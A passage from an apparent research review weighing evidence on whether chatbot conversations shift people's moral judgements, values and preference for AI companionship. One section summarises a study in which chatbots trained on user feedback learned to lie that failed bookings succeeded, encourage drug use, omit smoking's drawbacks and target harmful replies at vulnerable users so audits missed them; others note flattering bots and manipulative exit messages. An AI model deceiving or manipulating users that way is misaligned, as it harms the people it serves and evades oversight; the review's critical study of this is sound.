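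That stable average does not rule out regression to the mean. People who give an unusually high rating one day tend to give a lower one next time, and those who give an unusually low rating tend to give a higher one. Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, this drift would look like persuasion. Among the undiscussed situations, upward and downward drift would cancel out, leaving the average stable.

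Teng and colleagues therefore compared high ratings with high ratings and low with low. Over the five minutes, only ratings of the situations that the chatbot had argued about changed, which is good evidence of an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, high ratings of undiscussed situations fell, while those that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed, so part of the two-week change would probably have happened without the chatbot, and the result doesn't support the paper's suggestion that the effect grew stronger.

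The title's reference to "moral values" also overstates the finding. The chatbot was instructed to bring up motives, pressures and whether the harm could be undone. Someone who hears a possible excuse for the manager can judge him less harshly while caring about fairness as much as before. To test for a change in values, the researchers could have asked about situations the chatbot had never mentioned.

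### Reported values

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values more directly. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then rated how much they resembled people with various values.

Before writing their advice on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

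The researchers calculated how much more weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, than to social ones, such as tradition and caring for others. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the average scores of a chatbot group after the first and second dilemmas, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are those of the group that read the text, the effect is

$$(C_2 - C_1) - (T_2 - T_1).$$

Conversations with all three chatbots moved people towards personal values, mainly because people gave more weight to success and status. On a scale from 1 to 6, the effect was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, or 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations.

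After the third dilemma, the differences were close to zero, between −0.06 and +0.08 points. That task took about six minutes, so the effect either wore off quickly or applied only to the dilemma people had just discussed. The standard errors were about 0.13 points, so the experiment could have missed a small remaining shift.

Because the comparison group also read AI-written text, the experiment tests the effect of conversation rather than exposure to AI. But the chatbot groups spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra time. Thinking about a job offer for four more minutes might make anyone's own ambitions seem more important.

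### An AI or a person

The third kind of outcome comes closest to a preference, because it compares two options. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. In two experiments, the researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of these choices. After a five-minute text conversation, participants said which they would choose in future. Of the 529 who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a person.

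The paper describes this as AI use increasing people's willingness to choose AI again. But participants' first choices suggest that most of the gap came from people becoming less willing to choose AI after talking to a friendly stranger. Among those who talked to an AI, the share choosing AI rose by only about two points, from about 68% before the five-minute conversation. Among those who talked to a person, it fell from 62% to 45.5%. These changes are approximate because the questions before and after the conversation were worded somewhat differently.

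People's beliefs changed too. After talking to an AI, participants thought AI was more supportive and less judgemental, even if they had originally wanted a human. Someone who has always wanted a kind listener might choose the AI next time because she has discovered that it can be one.

Shi and colleagues also ran a study with ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. The analysis covers 981 people. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human.

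| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The study had no group without AI, so the changes in the bottom row could partly reflect something else that happened that month. The comparison between topics is stronger because the researchers assigned the topics at random. It suggests that confiding in a chatbot makes people more willing to confide in one again, and that using one for other things does not.

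But the personal group started out 11 points more willing to choose an AI than the non-personal group. If the groups were of similar size, chance would rarely produce such a large gap. Dropout may explain it, since 1,911 people completed the first survey, almost twice as many as the analysis includes. If people who disliked confiding in an AI were more likely to leave the personal group, those who stayed would have been keener from the beginning. Adjusting for people's first answers, as the researchers did, can't fully correct for this.

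### Flattery and friends

Shi and colleagues varied what people talked about, while Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues varied how the chatbot behaved in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). (This is a different Ibrahim from the one who audited YouTube.) The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, such as whether to end a friendship. All three chatbots used the same model with different hidden instructions.

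People with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD), but they didn't spend less time with others. The researchers measured satisfaction during the three weeks, but surveyed the group without a chatbot only at the beginning and end. The two chatbots therefore had different effects, but we can't tell whether the flattering one lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

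The flattering chatbot also narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to seek advice from the chatbot and from friends and family, by 0.37 points (0.19 SD). But each group answered about its own chatbot, so this result doesn't necessarily show that preferences changed. Suppose that, both before and after the study, Dana would rate a flattering chatbot 5 and a neutral one 4. Her answer would depend on which one she was using, even though three weeks of conversation hadn't changed her preferences. Asking both groups about the same chatbot would have avoided this problem.

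In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. This shows what people like after a few messages, and a company would learn the same thing from users' ratings.

### What was left afterwards

The studies differ in how long they waited before their last measurement.

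| Outcome | Kind of measure | Last measured | Result at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immorality of a situation (Teng and colleagues) | Judgement | 14 to 16 days later | Still changed, though probably not all because of the chatbot |
| Personal and social values (Rahman and colleagues) | Reported value | After the next task | No detectable difference |
| AI or stranger, after five minutes (Shi and colleagues) | Choice | Straight after the chat | Changed |
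| AI or human, after a month (Shi and colleagues) | Choice | At the end of the 28 days | Changed |
| Satisfaction with human company (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Judgement | During the three weeks | Lower with flattery |
| Advice from the chatbot or from friends (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Rating of two options | During the three weeks | Smaller gap with flattery |

Only the first two studies checked what happened after people had stopped using the chatbot. Teng and colleagues used a chatbot that argued for a position, and later asked about the same situations. Rahman and colleagues used one that tried to stay neutral, and then moved on to a new dilemma. Because of these differences, the two studies don't show that shifts in judgements last while shifts in values fade.

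Repeated use may matter more than a single conversation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this with 3,534 people in the United Kingdom. They altered an open model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder by chosen amounts. After four weeks of conversations every weekday, people with warm versions scored 5.8 points higher out of 100 on interest in seeking AI companionship than people with cold ones. In a second experiment, a single conversation made no detectable difference a month later. Neither the warm nor the cold versions were ordinary chatbots, so some of the 5.8-point difference could come from the cold versions putting people off.

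What people say they want may also differ from what they do. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) asked participants four weeks after the experiment whether they had kept up their assigned daily activity. Of the 14 people who had continued with the companion chatbot, 6 were still using it. Of the 40 people in the comparison group who had continued with word games, 26 were still playing.

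### Did people guess the purpose?

Participants who work out what researchers expect may answer accordingly. Some of the participants in Teng and colleagues' study may well have guessed its purpose, because they rated a situation, discussed it with a chatbot and immediately rated it again. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing, and no more or less likeable, than the neutral one. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the persuasion, but those ratings don't show whether they had guessed. Participants' ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved barely changed, which is slight evidence that they weren't simply agreeing with the chatbot.

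Rahman and colleagues told participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, and revealed its real purpose only at the end. Participants who noticed the repeated questions about values would still have had little reason to favour personal values, since the chatbot wasn't supposed to take a side. Ibrahim and colleagues also kept participants from knowing which version they had.

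The risk is greater in the experiments by Shi and colleagues. Participants knew whether they were talking to an AI, and the researchers asked them before and afterwards who they would prefer. The researchers also suggest that participants who got the opposite of what they asked for might have answered strategically the second time, though this concern applies mainly to the five-minute conversations.

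### Does optimisation cause the shift?

Talking to a chatbot could change what people want for reasons other than its being trained to please them. In the experiments so far, researchers chose the topic or wrote the instructions. To find out what optimisation does, they would have to train otherwise identical versions for different goals, randomly assign real users to them and measure the users' preferences.

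*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early step, which was to train chatbots on simulated users. The researchers started with a small open model that had already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated the replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot to produce more of what got a thumbs up. The chatbot learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, and to encourage users to take drugs when they wanted that encouragement.

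In another setting, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Simulated recommenders also learned to exploit this incentive to change people. But Williams and colleagues call this chatbot setting unrealistic, and they wrote the rules for how its users would react. They didn't test real users because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

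The most worrying result is that when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to recognise these vulnerable users from their descriptions and give harmful replies only to them. Filtering out harmful conversations during training helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. With the booking tool, for example, the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk people out of the trip.

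*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) later tested chatbots on real people. It used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's beliefs. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made the chatbot more persuasive. So changing what a chatbot is optimised for can change its effect on people. But this chatbot was optimised to persuade, whereas the worry about optimising for approval is that persuasion could be a side effect.

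Meta has come closest to making the missing comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given in training to a predicted "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a reply. They then randomly assigned Meta AI users to the versions.

| Version | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users |
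|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% |

Users give hearts to about one reply in a thousand, so in a million replies the aggressive version would get about 1,280 hearts instead of 1,000. Its tone became more positive and bubbly. Training too hard for hearts could make a model end its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which exploits people's habit of ending conversations with a heart. The extra weight on hearts lowered the models' scores for helpfulness and safety.

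This is a real experiment on optimisation, but it measured how users reacted to the replies, not whether the users themselves changed. More hearts could mean that people came to want a bubblier chatbot, or that they had always liked bubbly replies and were now getting more of them. Han and colleagues could have looked for differences in preference by later giving all three groups the same chatbot and asking them the same questions. No published study appears to have done this with chatbot versions trained for different levels of approval or engagement.

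Existing studies support parts of the argument separately. Training a Meta chatbot to earn heart reactions made its tone warmer, and in an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, weeks with a warmer chatbot increased people's interest in AI companionship. But the warm chatbots in the two studies may differ greatly in warmth, so we can't simply combine the results.

Kirk and colleagues also found a reason training on quick ratings might favour warmth. In the first conversation, people rated warm versions 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference had fallen to 4 points. A company that collects ratings after one conversation would overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot after a month.

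### Audits and usage logs

An audit can help connect experiments to the chatbots people use. Kirk and colleagues sent 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and scored how much each reply tried to build a relationship. The scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The researchers then placed the models on the same scale as their own altered versions, where the coldest version is −1, the unaltered model is 0 and the warmest is +1. The typical 2025 model was at about 0.3. Interest in companionship peaked at about 0.5, so commercial chatbots were already near the level with the largest effect. The audit doesn't show whether training for approval caused the rise in scores.

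Audits can also find behaviour worth testing on people. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) studies the manipulative messages that companion apps send when users try to leave, and tests in an experiment whether such messages keep people talking. The experiment also examines why people stay, since staying out of guilt or anger isn't evidence that someone enjoys the app.

A chatbot that treats only certain people badly is harder to catch. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the manipulative models that Williams and colleagues had trained, especially when only 2% of users were vulnerable. If an auditor drew 50 user profiles at random from such a population, the chance of including no vulnerable user would be

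$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

Even if the auditor included a vulnerable user's profile, a single bad conversation would hardly change the average score. Auditors can create more profiles of vulnerable users, but they have to guess which details the chatbot responds to. The company has less need to guess because it can check the conversations the chatbot was trained on.

Usage logs contain real users' details and everything the chatbot wrote to them. In the month-long study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues used language models to classify the messages. People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose an AI for personal issues afterwards, even after adjusting for their first answer and assigned topic. But people who were already warming to AI may have confided in it more, and a chatbot validates feelings when someone talks about them. The logs therefore have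 the same confounding problem as records of YouTube viewing.

Chat logs also leave out the rest of a person's life. If Dana used to call her brother after a bad day and now opens a chatbot, the log shows the new conversation but not that she stopped calling him.
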